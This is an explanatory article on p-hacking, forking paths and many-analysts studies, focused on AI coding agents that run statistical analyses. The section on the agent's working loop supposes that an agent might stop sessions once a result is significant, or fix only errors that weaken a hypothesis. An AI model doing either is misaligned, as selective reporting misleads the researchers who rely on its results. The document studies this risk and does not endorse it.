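# Analytic flexibility and p-hacking in data analysis run by AI

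## Hypothesis tests, analytic choices and AI analysts

Analytic flexibility is the freedom to choose among several defensible ways of analyzing one dataset to answer one question. Two competent analysts can exclude different people, measure the outcome differently or adjust for different background variables, and reach different answers without either making a mistake. This freedom also lets an analyst who wants a particular answer look for an analysis that gives it. One form of this is p-hacking, which means trying several analyses and reporting one because it is statistically significant, without disclosing the others.

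Since 2025, researchers have been able to hand most of this work to an AI analyst, a language-model agent that writes and runs analysis code, reads the output and writes a report. The agent faces the same choices as a human analyst but makes them much faster. How it makes those choices, and whether its user's wishes influence them, matters to anyone who relies on the results.

### A small test, worked through

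Suppose a city offers a ten-week mathematics course to 200 adults and draws lots, so that 100 take it now and 100 wait. Everyone then takes the same test. The course group averages 73 points and the waiting group 70. The 3-point difference is the estimate, the best single figure for the course's effect. The null hypothesis is the claim that the course has no effect and that the difference arose by chance from who was assigned to each group.

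Chance can produce larger gaps between groups when scores vary more widely. If the scores' standard deviation (roughly, the typical distance from the average) is 12 points, the difference between the averages of two groups of 100 has a standard error of 12 × √(2/100), or about 1.7 points, which is the typical size of gap that the lottery alone would produce. The p-value is the probability of a result at least as extreme as the one observed if there were no real effect and the analyst had fixed the analysis in advance. Here it is 0.08. By convention, a result is statistically significant when its p-value is below a chosen threshold, usually 0.05, so this result is not significant at that threshold.

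The 95% confidence interval, a range of effects compatible with the data, runs from −0.3 to 6.3 points. An analyst who computed such intervals in many studies would capture the true effect in about 95% of them. In a test like this one, the interval includes zero whenever the p-value is above 0.05.

The calculation of a p-value assumes that the course is useless, so a p-value of 0.08 does not mean there is an 8% chance that it is useless. The definition also requires that the analyst fixed the analysis in advance, a condition people often overlook.

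Suppose the analyst now adjusts for a test that everyone sat before the course. If earlier scores correlate with later ones at 0.5, and both groups had the same earlier average, the estimate stays at 3 points. But the adjustment removes some of the variation in scores, so the standard error falls to about 1.5 and the p-value to 0.04, which makes the result significant. Many statisticians would recommend this adjustment, but it becomes a problem if the analyst makes it because the first p-value was 0.08.

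### From one question to 720 analyses

The earlier test score is one choice among many. A specification is one complete set of such choices: outcome, predictor, sample, exclusions, control variables, model and error calculation. With the predictor held fixed (took the course or waited), the others multiply like this:

| Decision | Options an analyst could defend | Number | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
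| Outcome | Total score; score on the topics taught; score on a retest three months later | 3 | 3 |
| Exclusions | None; unfinished tests; people who skipped most sessions; both | 4 | 12 |
| Subgroup | Everyone; men; women; under 40; 40 and over | 5 | 60 |
| Control variables | None; earlier score; earlier score, age and schooling | 3 | 180 |
| Model | Ordinary linear regression; a version that gives extreme scores less weight | 2 | 360 |
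| Error calculation | Treat people as independent; allow for classmates' scores to move together | 2 | 720 |

One more yes-or-no decision would bring the total to 1,440. Some of these options also change the estimand, which is the exact quantity an analysis is meant to estimate. Dropping people who skipped most sessions moves the analysis from the effect of *offering* the course toward the effect of *attending* it, and gives up some of the protection that the lottery provided. Other options, such as the error calculation, change only the stated uncertainty.

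Finally, the analyst chooses which of the 720 results to report, whether one, several or all of them, and which to put in the abstract. Because all 720 come from the same 200 people, they tend to be correlated, so they don't amount to 720 independent chances of a false positive. They still provide far more than one chance, so an undisclosed search produces false findings more often than the 5% threshold would suggest.

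### Fishing, forking paths and hypotheses written afterwards

It is tempting to think that an analyst who ran only one test has nothing to worry about. Gelman and Loken (2013), in *The garden of forking paths*, argued otherwise, and their notation makes the point compactly. Write *y* for the data, *T* for the test and φ for the whole bundle of analytic choices. They distinguished four procedures:

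1. *T(y)*: a single test, with no choices to make.
2. *T(y; φ)*: many tests are possible, and the researcher picks one before seeing the data.
3. *T(y; φ(y))*: the researcher runs one test, but would have run a different one had the data come out differently.
4. *T(y; φ_best(y))*: the researcher runs many tests and reports the best.

The last of these is fishing, which is p-hacking if the analyst doesn't disclose the search. The one before it is the garden of forking paths. Suppose the analyst of the mathematics course notices a cluster of very low scores in the course group, all from people who left the test early. Dropping unfinished tests seems sensible, and the single regression that follows gives p = 0.03. If the low scores had been in the waiting group, the same analyst might have kept everyone and thought that sensible too. Even though the analyst ran only one test and didn't search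 for a result, the p-value is no longer valid, because it is calculated for a fixed procedure and this procedure depends on the data.

Michael Wiebe, a doctoral student in economics, questioned this distinction in *Forking paths come from choices in data processing* (2018). He asked Gelman whether a study that could have reported an effect for men, an effect for women, or a difference between the two was just a case of running many tests and reporting the significant ones. In Gelman and Loken's account, the researcher need not have run the other comparisons. They matter because different data would have led the researcher to them. Gelman had made the same point in *The problems with p-values are not just with p-values* (2016), a comment on the American Statistical Association's statement on p-values. The association said that readers must know how many analyses the researchers conducted,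 and which ones. Gelman replied that readers must also know what the researchers would have done with different data.

Gelman and Loken drew their evidence from published psychology. Beall and Tracy reported that women at peak fertility, defined as days 6–14 of the menstrual cycle, were three times more likely to wear red or pink than women on all other days. In the same journal in the same year, Durante and colleagues tested a closely related idea about voting, but compared days 7–14 with days 17–25 and left out the remaining days. Each team found a statistically significant result using its own choice of days. Beall and Tracy responded that they had set out to test one specific hypothesis based on earlier work. Gelman and Loken accepted this but said that it did not settle the matter, because one scientific hypothesis corresponds to many statistical ones, such as red only, pink only, both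 together, or an effect in students but not older women.

The argument's weakness is that nobody can observe what those researchers would have done with other data. Gelman and Loken inferred it from the mismatched rules and from the lack of preregistration (a dated record of the analysis plan, made before the researchers see the data). They concluded that the evidence for the findings was weaker than the p-values implied, but did not say the findings were false. They had some sympathy for the reply that researchers should report whatever they found, even if other data would have led to a different paper, but noted that a researcher who takes this position can no longer use the p-value as an argument.

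Post hoc hypothesizing concerns how a hypothesis is presented, not how it is tested. Kerr (1998), in *HARKing*, named it "hypothesizing after the results are known" and defined it as presenting a hypothesis suggested by one's results as if it had come first. If the results suggest that the course helps only women over 40, and the report opens by predicting that, its author has done this, even if they ran few tests. A researcher can also state a hypothesis in advance and then p-hack the test of it. Kerr suspected that the costs of post hoc hypothesizing exceed its benefits but treated the question as open, and it remains so. Rubin (2022), in *The Costs of HARKing*, examined each of Kerr's twelve potential costs and argued that critics overstate them.

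The forking-paths idea is the most useful of these for AI analysts because it does not depend on what the analyst intended or was aware of doing. It is also easier to test on AI agents than on people, who remember the first dataset when they are given a second. An experimenter can repeatedly run the same agent from scratch, with the same instructions but altered data, and see whether its analytic choices change.

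### The working loop of an AI analyst

A chatbot replies to messages with text, while a coding agent such as Anthropic's Claude Code or OpenAI's Codex can also open files, write and run scripts, and act on the results. Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* divides this cycle into three phases that blend together: gathering context, taking action and verifying results. Brookings' *The train has left the station*, a commentary by social scientists who work with these agents, describes the same cycle from the user's side. The researcher writes instructions, often in a file that the agent reads at the start, then approves or amends the agent's proposed plan. The agent then writes code in R or Python, runs it, corrects errors, revises and drafts the report, under heavy or light supervision.

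In the mathematics-course example, the prompt might be "Did the course raise test scores? Write up the result." The agent opens the data file and prints some summaries. If these include average scores by group, the agent has seen the direction of the effect before it chooses an outcome or an exclusion rule. Its first regression gives p = 0.08.

Every later decision can depend on that number. OpenAI's *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* explains that earlier messages and tool calls stay in the prompt as the conversation goes on. The 0.08 is therefore part of the text from which the model generates its next step. That step might be to add the earlier test score as a control, drop the unfinished tests, split the sample by age or look for bugs. Galiani, López and Sosa (2026), in *AI Agents and Prompt Engineering in Econometric Coding*, found that using an agent removes almost all the failures in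 which a script does not run, but only about half of those in which it runs and returns a wrong value. Many silent errors therefore remain, and an analyst who looks for them only after a disappointing result will fix those that weakened support for the hypothesis but leave in place any that strengthened it.

When to stop an analysis is also an analytic choice. According to Anthropic's *Loop engineering*, an ordinary session ends when Claude judges the task complete or needs more information from the user. If Claude is more likely to judge the task complete after a significant result than after a null one, sessions will tend to end on significant results even though no one decided to p-hack. Whether agents behave this way is an empirical question that the loop alone doesn't settle. Writing the report involves further choices about which estimate to present first, whether to include the other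 regressions, and how to word the hypothesis in the introduction.

The user can step in at any point, and a request such as "try it without the outliers" is an analytic choice like any other. It is less clear how often users step in. Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026), in *Science at the Frontier*, studied 1,819 academic scientists using ChatGPT and found that they asked it to clarify, check or revise its output after about a third of requests. The study covered chat messages, not agent sessions, and scientists may check a good deal without typing anything.

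*Is AI Replacing Human Research Assistants?* (Wallsten, 2026) documents some of these analytic choices. Claude read the acknowledgments of 11,718 working papers from the National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER), where many economists first circulate their work, and carried the project through to a drafted text. Wallsten froze the protocol before the coding began and logged 40 later amendments, each with its date and a note of what the study had shown by then. The share of papers thanking a research assistant fell after the release of ChatGPT. Compared with 2018 and 2019 alone, the fall has a p-value of 0.04 across all papers and 0.08 after a correction for credits that authors add in later revisions. Wallsten reported both figures, though a less scrupulous report could have given only the first, and also disclosed which groupings of papers were chosen after looking at the results.

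### How common such agents are

*Coding agents in the social sciences* (Anthropic, 2026) surveyed 1,260 quantitative social scientists in February and March 2026. While 81% had tried generative AI in their research, only 20% used a coding agent more than once a week. The share using one that often was 39% among economists, 25% among political scientists and 6% or less in public health, education and communication. Among agent users, 97% had AI write code to analyze quantitative data.

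The 20% could be too high or too low. Anthropic recruited respondents for a study that offered free access to Claude, which probably attracted enthusiasts. But the question covered only command-line tools, so it missed anyone who used agents solely through a desktop app.

It is also probably out of date. Johnston, Holtz and colleagues (2026) report in *The Shift to Agentic AI* that the number of active Codex users grew more than fivefold in the first half of 2026, fastest among people outside software development, though they do not count researchers separately. No later survey repeats Anthropic's question. The nearest is an April and May poll of 322 members of a public policy research association, summarized in PolicyViz's *Many Researchers Use AI. Most Want Their Professional Associations to Help* (2026). In that poll, 29% had used AI coding tools, a wider category than agents. Codreanu,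 Imas and colleagues (2026) found in *AI in Science* that nearly half of more than 600 scientists used AI of some kind every day.

Data analysis is a large part of what researchers ask Claude to do. Anthropic's *AI for scientific discovery* (2026) examined about 207,000 research sessions. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Study Finds Claude Research Use Centers on Data Analysis* (2026) reports that analysis made up 48.1% of the research sessions in Claude Code, while coming up with ideas and hypotheses made up 2.1%.

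Little of this shows in published papers. Wallsten found that statements of AI use had risen from none to about one NBER paper in twenty. Publication lags explain part of the gap between use and disclosure, but for now readers can seldom tell whether an agent helped choose the specification. A Brookings commentary raises a further concern, "collective p-hacking", which disclosure in individual papers would not fix. If hundreds of researchers use agents to analyze the same popular dataset, some will find patterns in noise even if each runs a single honest analysis.

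## How searching through analyses produces false findings

A false positive is a statistically significant result where there is no real effect. An analyst who runs a single test, fixed in advance, at the 0.05 threshold accepts a 5% chance of a false positive. Each further test the analyst is willing to try raises that chance.

### The chance of at least one false positive

Write α for the threshold, and suppose that none of the effects under test is real. Each test then has probability α of coming out significant and 1 − α of not doing so. If the tests are independent, meaning that the result of one carries no information about the others, the probability that all *k* of them come out non-significant is (1 − α) multiplied by itself *k* times. The probability of at least one false positive is what remains:

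1 − (1 − α)^*k*

If the tests are independent and there are no real effects, the chance of at least one false positive at α = 0.05 is 5% for one test, 23% for five, 64% for twenty and 99.4% for a hundred. With fourteen tests, a false positive is already more likely than not. These figures count significant results in either direction. An analyst who would report only a benefit has a 2.5% chance of a false positive per test, or 40% across twenty tests.

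The 720 analyses of the mathematics course aren't independent, since one that drops four unfinished tests uses almost the same data as one that keeps them. If the lottery happened to put stronger students in the course group, that imbalance will affect the results of most of the 720. A second specification would add no risk of a false finding if it always agreed with the first, and the full amount in the formula if it were unrelated, so real specifications add an amount somewhere in between.

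Szucs (2016), in *A Tutorial on Hunting Statistical Significance by Chasing N*, explains how false positives accumulate when data are tested repeatedly. If 40 datasets contain no real effect, a first round of tests gives about two false positives. Adding one participant to each dataset changes the data slightly, and a second round again gives about two, but not necessarily in the same datasets. The error rate in each round is still 5%, but the share of datasets that have produced a false positive at least once keeps growing.

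Pocock (1978), in *Size of cancer clinical trials and stopping rules*, tabulated how the false positive rate rises when researchers test a trial's results repeatedly as patients join, so that each test shares most of its data with the one before. The last column below converts each of Pocock's rates into the number of independent tests that would produce the same rate.

| Number of tests | False-positive rate, independent tests | False-positive rate, repeated looks at growing data | Equivalent number of independent tests |
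|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% | 1 |
| 5 | 23% | 14% | 3 |
| 20 | 64% | 25% | 6 |
| 100 | 99.4% | 37% | 9 |
| 1,000 | over 99.9% | 53% | 15 |

Correlation between analyses greatly slows the growth of the false-positive rate but doesn't stop it. In Pocock's table, the rate reaches 100% with unlimited looks at the data, but only if new patients keep arriving forever. A fixed data file gains no new data, so the rate for 720 specifications may level off well below 100%. The level depends on how much the specifications differ from one another, which can't be inferred from their number.

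### Why the selected estimate is too large

Searching also exaggerates the size of effects. Suppose twenty cities each run the mathematics course, the course is useless in all of them, and only the city with the best result publishes. Each city's estimate is an independent draw from a normal distribution centered on zero, and the largest of twenty such draws averages about 1.87 standard errors. With the original example's standard error of 1.7 points, the city that publishes would on average report a gain of 3.2 points, slightly more than the 3-point difference that first looked promising. The best of five draws averages 1.16 standard errors and the best of a hundred 2.51, so the exaggeration grows with the number of cities, but more and more slowly.

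A single analyst choosing among twenty specifications gets less than this, because the estimates are correlated. If every pair has correlation ρ, the average maximum is multiplied by √(1 − ρ). A correlation of 0.75 halves it to 0.93 standard errors, or about 1.6 points, which is still a sizable apparent effect for a course with no true effect.

Searching through analyses can also lead an analyst to overstate a real effect. In the original example, an estimate must exceed about 3.3 points to be significant. If the course truly adds 1 point, every significant positive estimate overstates its benefit more than threefold, even without a search. A search makes the analyst more likely to find and report one of these overstated estimates.

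Large samples reduce this distortion because smaller differences can reach significance. In *Big little lies*, Stefan and Schönbrodt (2023) simulated studies with no true effect. Without p-hacking, the estimated effects form a single hump around zero. P-hacking adds a hump on each side, made up of the successful searches, and these humps are closer to zero when samples are larger. Two groups of 50 need a difference of about 0.4 standard deviations to reach significance, while two groups of 300 need only about 0.16. Readers of a large study therefore have some protection if they check the effect size as well as the p-value. However, in most of the simulations, adding participants made little or no difference to the false-positive rate.

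### What each tactic does to the error rate

In a demonstration with real participants, Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn (2011) reported in *False-Positive Psychology* that undergraduates who listened to the Beatles' "When I'm Sixty-Four" were nearly a year and a half younger, by date of birth, than those who heard an instrumental track (p = 0.04). The data were real and the statistical test was standard. Later in the paper, they disclosed what the first account had left out: a third song, ten further questions, a check of the results after roughly every ten participants, and a p-value of 0.33 without an adjustment for father's age.

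They then simulated such choices one at a time, generating 15,000 random samples with no real effect and counting how often at least one of the permitted analyses was significant. Stefan and Schönbrodt later did the same for twelve tactics. Every rate in the table would be 5% if the analyst had fixed a single test in advance.

| Tactic | What the simulated researcher did | False-positive rate | Source |
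|---|---|---|---|
| Several outcomes | Tested two outcomes correlated at 0.5, and their average | 9.5% | Simmons and colleagues |
| Several outcomes | Tested up to ten uncorrelated outcomes | About 40% | Stefan and Schönbrodt |
| Optional stopping | Tested 20 people per group, then added 10 per group if the result was not significant | 7.7% | Simmons and colleagues |
| Optional stopping | Started at 10 per group and tested after every addition, up to 50 | 22% | Simmons and colleagues |
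| Covariates | Tested with and without gender as a control, and with its interaction | 11.7% | Simmons and colleagues |
| Conditions | Ran three conditions and reported any two, or all three | 12.6% | Simmons and colleagues |
| Subgroups | Tested everyone, then each half of one two-way split | Just over 10% | Stefan and Schönbrodt |
| Exclusions | Tried twelve rules for removing outliers | Almost 30% | Stefan and Schönbrodt |
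| Transformations | Tried logarithms, reciprocals and square roots | Over 25% | Stefan and Schönbrodt |
| Choice of test | Switched between standard and robust versions of one test | About 7.5% | Stefan and Schönbrodt |

The false-positive rates vary because some analyses are more correlated than others. Different versions of one test nearly always agree, so switching between them adds few false positives, whereas ten unrelated outcomes behave like the independent tests in the formula. Szucs found the same with subgroups. Ten ways of splitting a sample in two, all unrelated to the outcome, gave a rate of 40%, as the formula predicts for ten tests. In Stefan and Schönbrodt's simulations, covariates raised the rate much more when they correlated with the outcome, because controlling for a variable unrelated to the outcome barely changes the estimate.

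Optional stopping needs a supply of new participants, so an AI analyst with a finished data file can't do it in the ordinary sense. But it can always exclude data, and exclusions are easy to justify. Simmons and colleagues read roughly 30 articles in one psychology journal and found different cutoffs for a "too fast" reaction time, including 100, 150, 200 and 300 milliseconds. None of these cutoffs is wrong, so an analyst who wants a particular answer can choose the one that favors it.

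An exclusion rule can produce false findings even when the analyst runs only one test, if it removes more values from one side of the data than the other. Szucs removed the three most negative values from samples with no real effect and tested the rest. For samples of 7 to 23 people, more than a quarter of the results were significant. An analyst who checks only the inconvenient cases for problems does a milder version of this.

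Combining tactics raises the rates further, but the two sets of simulations differ on how much. Simmons and colleagues reached 61% with all four of their main tactics, whereas four independent attempts with the same individual rates would give only about 36%. The likely reason is that the options multiply, as they did in the 720 analyses of the mathematics course, because every outcome can be combined with every covariate and every pair of conditions. Stefan and Schönbrodt had their simulated researcher try one tactic after another, and the gains diminished. Removing outliers added 3.5 percentage points to the error rate as the last step of a series, but would have added 10 on its own. An automated search is closer to the simulations by Simmons and colleagues, since a script can run every combination as easily as it can try tactics one by one.

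All these figures assume that there is no real effect to find. *Questionable research practices may have little effect on replicability* argues that a researcher who keeps collecting data also detects more real effects, so the net harm to the literature may be small. This objection is fair for mild tactics but fails for aggressive ones, because the chance of detecting a real effect can't exceed 100%. A researcher who starts with a 50% chance can at most double it, while the combined search of Simmons and colleagues multiplies the false-positive rate by twelve.

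### Slow and fast p-hacking

A popular way to look for p-hacking in published research is to compare the number of p-values just below 0.05 with the number just above. If researchers nudge their results below 0.05, there should be too many p-values at 0.049 and too few at 0.051. Simonsohn (2020), in *p-hacking fast and slow*, objected to a study of 25 economics journals that used such imbalances to rank research methods by trustworthiness.

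The objection depends on how much the p-value changes between attempts. Suppose a regression on 25,000 observations gives p = 0.09, and the researcher drops 57 of them and runs it again. The new p-value will be close to the old one. A researcher who approaches 0.05 in small steps will end up just below it, and many researchers doing this will produce a visible cluster of results there. Simonsohn calls this slow p-hacking.

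In an experiment with 14 versions of a message to households, a researcher might compare one pair of versions after another. If none of the messages works, each p-value is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, and two unrelated p-values differ by a third on average. One pair might give 0.72 and the next 0.001. This is fast p-hacking. It doesn't pile up p-values just below 0.05, because they jump around so much that a significant one is equally likely to fall anywhere below 0.05. Simonsohn simulated both kinds of p-hacking, with successive results correlated at 0.75 for slow and zero for fast, and set them to be equally harmful. Each raised the false-positive rate to about 30%, but only slow p-hacking produced a bunch of p-values just below the threshold.

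A literature without a pile of p-values just below the significance threshold may be as unreliable as one with it. A pile indicates some kind of selective reporting, but its height is a poor measure of how much, and journals can create one by rejecting results that narrowly miss significance. Simonsohn suspects that slow p-hacking is more common in observational research and fast p-hacking in experiments, but notes that nobody has established this.

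The shape of the p-value distribution also depends on when the researcher stops. In Stefan and Schönbrodt's simulations, researchers who reported their first significant result produced a sharp break at 0.05. Those who ran a whole batch of analyses and reported the smallest p-value, significant or not, produced a smooth slope with no break, although both strategies had the same false-positive rate. If an AI analyst fits a hundred models and then chooses the one with the smallest p-value, there is little reason to expect its results to cluster just below 0.05.

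### When each result guides the next choice

The simulated researchers above worked through a fixed list of analyses, but a real analyst chooses each analysis based on what the last one showed. Statisticians call this adaptive data analysis, and it means the false-positive rate can no longer be calculated just by counting the tests that were run.

The simplest case is Gelman and Loken's garden of forking paths, and its effect on the false-positive rate can sometimes be calculated. An analyst of the mathematics course plots the scores, sees whether men or women show the larger gap between the course and waiting groups, and tests only that sex. If there are as many men as women and their scores vary equally, this gives the same p-value as testing both sexes and reporting the smaller p-value. The false-positive rate is therefore 9.75%, the rate for two independent tests, even though the analyst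 can truthfully report running only one.

*Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) describes an adaptive analysis as a series of steps, each of which receives the same dataset and the outputs of all earlier steps. A session with an AI analyst has this form because earlier outputs stay in its prompt. The paper also limits how much this can raise the false positive rate. If the analyst has seen *b* yes-or-no answers from the data before choosing the final test, those answers could have led to at most 2^*b* different tests, so the chance of a false positive is at most 2^*b* × α, where α is the significance level. With α at 5%, the bound is 40% after three answers. After five it exceeds 100% and so guarantees nothing, and a single regression table carries much more information than five yes-or-no answers.

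Suppose the 200 adults also answered 100 yes-or-no questions that have nothing to do with mathematics. By chance, people who answer yes to a given question will score slightly higher or slightly lower on average than people who answer no. The analyst notes which answer to each question goes with higher scores, gives each person a point for every such answer, and adds up the points. The individual correlations are tiny, about 0.06 on average, but because the analyst has lined them all up in the same direction, the total will correlate with the test score at about 0.5, with a p-value far below one in a billion.

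The analyst looked at 100 correlations and ran one final test. Disclosing all 101 analyses and tightening the significance threshold to match would not help, because the final test's p-value is small enough to pass any such correction. The correction accounts for 101 analyses, but the analyst used the data to choose the final test from 2^100 possible ones.

*Preserving Statistical Validity in Adaptive Data Analysis* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2014) shows that choosing questions based on earlier answers can increase the amount of data needed. If the analyst lists *m* questions in advance, the data needed to answer all of them accurately grows with the logarithm of *m*, so going from 20 questions to 400 only doubles it. If each question may depend on earlier answers, and the analyst computes every answer from the same data, the amount needed can grow in proportion to *m*, so the same increase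 in questions can require twenty times as much data. The paper also presents methods for answering such dependent questions with far less data.

The analyst with the 100 questions is a worst case, but in practice analysts also fit noise without setting out to. Dwork and colleagues point to the prediction contests on the website Kaggle, where entrants repeatedly submit models, see their scores on a hidden test set and adjust. When the organizers score the final entries on fresh data, the results often show that entrants had fitted their models to quirks of the reused test set. In an older simulation, the statistician David Freedman picked out the variables that looked significant, then ran a regression on those variables with the same data. These two steps were enough to produce statistically significant results where no relationship existed.

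### A specification for two cents

Until recently, the labor involved limited how many analyses researchers could search through. Stefan and Schönbrodt assumed that in a plausible search, researchers do not automate the work, know only a few ways to handle outliers and eventually lose patience. They left out most combinations of covariates because trying them all would have required a script. Even so, they found that a single tactic, used with reasonable effort, could typically raise the false-positive rate to at least 30%.

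With an AI analyst, those limits mostly disappear. *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths* (Miao, Pritchard and Zou, 2026) reports a cost of 1.6 cents per specification. At that rate, all 720 analyses of the mathematics course would cost about $12. If each took a person half an hour, they would take nine working weeks. Ten possible control variables allow 1,024 sets of controls, and running every one would cost about $16.

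Running a thousand times as many specifications on one dataset increases false findings by less than a thousandfold because, judging by Pocock's figures, the later specifications mostly repeat the earlier ones. AI probably has a larger effect on how many questions get a thorough search. A researcher who would once have pursued a disappointing result only for a favorite hypothesis can now do so for every hypothesis. The researcher can even do this without deciding to, by asking an agent to "look into" a null result and reading its summary. Adaptive search also becomes faster, since an agent can read each table and choose the next model within seconds, and it can give a reasonable justification for every step.

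At this price, analysts can also no longer cite cost as a reason for reporting only one analysis. An analyst who spends $12 to search through the 720 results has the complete set and could publish all of it. Independent reanalysis also becomes more affordable. *When AI Analysts Disagree* (2026) reran a many-analysts study with AI agents for $1,558 in about 25 hours, a small fraction of what the original study with human teams required.

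## What human teams found when they analyzed the same data

In a many-analysts study, independent analysts test the same hypothesis on the same data, and the organizers compare their answers. Menkveld, Dreber and colleagues (2024), in *Nonstandard Errors*, estimated that their study of human analysts took about 27 years of work in total. Researchers have since given some of the same datasets to AI analysts, so these studies provide the human baseline for comparison. They also show how much results can vary when analysts have little reason to p-hack. The two largest studies described here promised every team coauthorship regardless of its findings.

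### Red cards, brain scans and immigration

In *Many analysts, one data set*, Silberzahn, Uhlmann and colleagues (2018) gave 29 teams the same data and asked whether soccer referees are more likely to give red cards to players with dark skin than to players with light skin. The teams' estimated odds ratios ranged from 0.89 to 2.93, meaning that dark-skinned players' odds of getting a red card were anywhere from 11% lower than light-skinned players' odds to almost triple them. The median was 1.31, or 31% higher odds. Twenty teams found that dark-skinned players were more likely to get a red card by a statistically significant margin, and nine did not.

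In *Variability in the analysis of a single neuroimaging dataset by many teams*, Botvinik-Nezer, Holzmeister and colleagues (2020) gave 70 teams the same brain scans and nine hypotheses fixed in advance. The scans came from 108 people making decisions about gambles (described in *fMRI data of mixed gambles from the Neuroimaging Analysis Replication and Prediction Study*). Each hypothesis linked activity in a particular brain region to some feature of the gamble, and teams answered yes or no. No two teams processed the data in the same way. According to *The Failure of Blobology*, a commentary on the study, 84% of teams answered yes to one hypothesis and 6% answered yes to some others. On five of the nine, between a fifth and just over a third of teams said yes.

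The commentary adds that the yes-or-no format creates some of this disagreement. Two teams with p-values of 0.04 and 0.06 have nearly the same evidence but give opposite answers. Teams don't always disagree this much. In *fNIRS reproducibility varies with data quality, analysis pipelines, and researcher experience*, a study of a brain-imaging method that uses light, at least 80% of 38 groups agreed on five of seven hypotheses.

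The third study was *Observing many researchers using the same data and hypothesis reveals a hidden universe of uncertainty* (Breznau, Rinke and colleagues, 2022). In it, 73 teams tested a long-standing claim in social science that immigration reduces public support for social policies. They were given immigration figures and survey data from 31 countries, with six questions about what governments should provide. Each team first reproduced an earlier published analysis, then designed its own and submitted a plan before running it.

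The 71 teams produced 1,253 estimates. Slightly more than half did not differ significantly from zero, a quarter were significantly negative, as the hypothesis predicts, and 17% were significantly positive. The teams also submitted 89 conclusions, because some judged two measures of immigration separately. They rejected the hypothesis in 54 of these, supported it in 23, and said in 12 that the data could not test it.

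### Nonstandard error

Menkveld and colleagues proposed a way to measure disagreement between teams. They gave 164 teams of finance researchers the same 720 million records of trades in a European stock-index future and asked for the average yearly change in six features of the market. Each team chose how to measure each feature and reported an estimate and a standard error.

While a standard error covers only chance variation between samples, a nonstandard error describes how much estimates vary when different analysts work on the same sample. In the paper's notation, team *j* reports

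*X_j* = *e_j* + *ε_j*

where *e_j* is the value that the team's method would settle on with unlimited data, and *ε_j* is sampling error. The nonstandard error is the interquartile range of the reported estimates, meaning the distance between the 25th and 75th percentiles. If all the teams agreed on one method, it would be zero. The more familiar standard deviation would have been useless here because of a few wild results. One team reported that market efficiency had changed by 74,491% a year, which alone pushed the average across teams to 446%, although the median was −1.1%.

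The last column below shows the interquartile range that sampling error alone would produce. It equals 1.35 times the teams' median standard error, assuming a normal distribution.

| Feature of the market | Median yearly change | Nonstandard error (percentage points) | Spread from sampling error (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Market efficiency (how closely prices follow a random walk) | −1.1% | 6.7 | 3.4 |
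| Realized bid-ask spread (a trading cost) | 0.0% | 7.5 | 6.8 |
| Clients' share of trading volume | −3.3% | 1.2 | 1.9 |
| Realized bid-ask spread on client orders | 0.1% | 5.9 | 5.9 |
| Share of client orders that are market orders (to trade at once) | 0.0% | 0.8 | 1.4 |
| Clients' gross trading revenue | 0.0% | 21.4 | 13.1 |

The nonstandard error ranges from a little over half the standard error to about twice the standard error. A paper that reports only a standard error therefore leaves out a source of uncertainty of roughly the same size. When the organizers asked the teams to predict the spread in their estimates, most guessed too low.

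The spread narrowed once teams learned from one another. After submitting their first results, they received comments from two anonymous reviewers, read the five highest-rated papers, and then submitted whatever estimates they now believed. The nonstandard error fell by 47.2% over the four stages, though no single step produced a statistically significant drop. This convergence is weaker evidence than it looks, because in the last stage teams no longer needed code that produced their numbers and could adopt those of a paper they admired. They might also have converged on a wrong answer. Breznau's teams could also revise their work after seeing the other results, but none did.

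### What the recorded choices explain

If analytic choices cause the spread in results, a list of those choices should predict which team gets which result. Breznau and colleagues tested this by identifying 166 decisions in the teams' models and keeping the 107 that at least three teams had made, such as the choice of outcome, countries and type of regression. They also tested characteristics of the researchers. Design choices explained 2.6% of the variance in the estimates, researchers' characteristics explained at most 1.2%, and experimental conditions explained a small further share. The remaining 95.2% was unexplained.

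That figure covers all the estimates, including differences among those from the same team, and teams submitted an average of 17.5 each. The unexplained share was 82.4% for differences between teams and 80.1% for their conclusions. Teams sometimes drew different conclusions from similar sets of estimates.

The organizers attributed the unexplained part to "idiosyncratic" decisions, many too small for researchers to notice making them, but some of it probably came from the way choices combine. As a benchmark, the organizers had a computer generate 2,304 specifications and tried to predict the results from 23 recorded decisions, which explained just over 16% of the variance. The computer made no unnoticed decisions, so most of the other 84% presumably came from combinations of choices. In the mathematics-course example, dropping unfinished tests might raise the estimate for the total score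 but lower it for the retest three months later. The exclusion rule would then have a large effect in each analysis but seem to have none on average. A later simulation, cited by Borjas and Breznau (2026) in *Ideological bias in the production of research findings*, supports this reading, since it found that single choices explain little of the variation and combinations explain much of it.

Mistakes also contributed to the differences between teams' results. Some of Breznau's teams changed their results after the organizers failed to reproduce them, because of coding errors or because the code didn't match the model the team had intended. In the finance study, an outside agency scored how well each team's code reproduced its results, and the average was 64.5 out of 100. The nonstandard error, which measures how much estimates vary across teams, was 25% smaller for teams that scored one standard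 deviation higher. It was 33% smaller for teams whose reviewers' ratings were one standard deviation higher.

Menkveld and colleagues traced some of the spread in their teams' results to particular decisions. For market efficiency, teams that compared price movements over seconds and minutes tended to find a decline, while some that compared days and months found an increase. Some of the spread also came from teams that estimated a yearly trend by averaging daily percentage changes. This method is hard to defend because it can show a large rise where there was none. For example, a quantity that halves one day and doubles the next is back where it started, but its average daily change is +25%. Using logarithms would have prevented this error.

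### One question or several

Critics of these studies say that teams disagreed partly because they weren't answering the same question. Engzell (2023), in *A universe of uncertainty hiding in plain sight*, pointed out that the immigration study tested several hypotheses, with two measures of immigration (the share of immigrants in the population and the yearly net change) and six policy outcomes, from pensions to housing. Immigration could reduce support for public housing and leave support for pensions unchanged. If two teams each reported one of these results, both would be right, because they had estimated different effects. Engzell thought it would be an overreaction to conclude from the spread of results that social science can't be trusted.

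Breznau and Rinke (2023), in *Reply to Engzell*, agreed that researchers should specify hypotheses carefully. But they said their study was meant to recreate a common situation in social science, in which researchers have a hypothesis and some data that seem suitable for testing it. They had not set out to find the best test of the study's hypothesis.

The twelve combinations of measure and outcome can't account for most of the spread on their own. The organizers included both choices among their predictors, and all the design choices together explained only 2.6% of the variance. But estimands can differ in less visible ways. A model that compares countries with one another estimates a different quantity from one that follows each country over time, even if both use the same outcome and measure of immigration.

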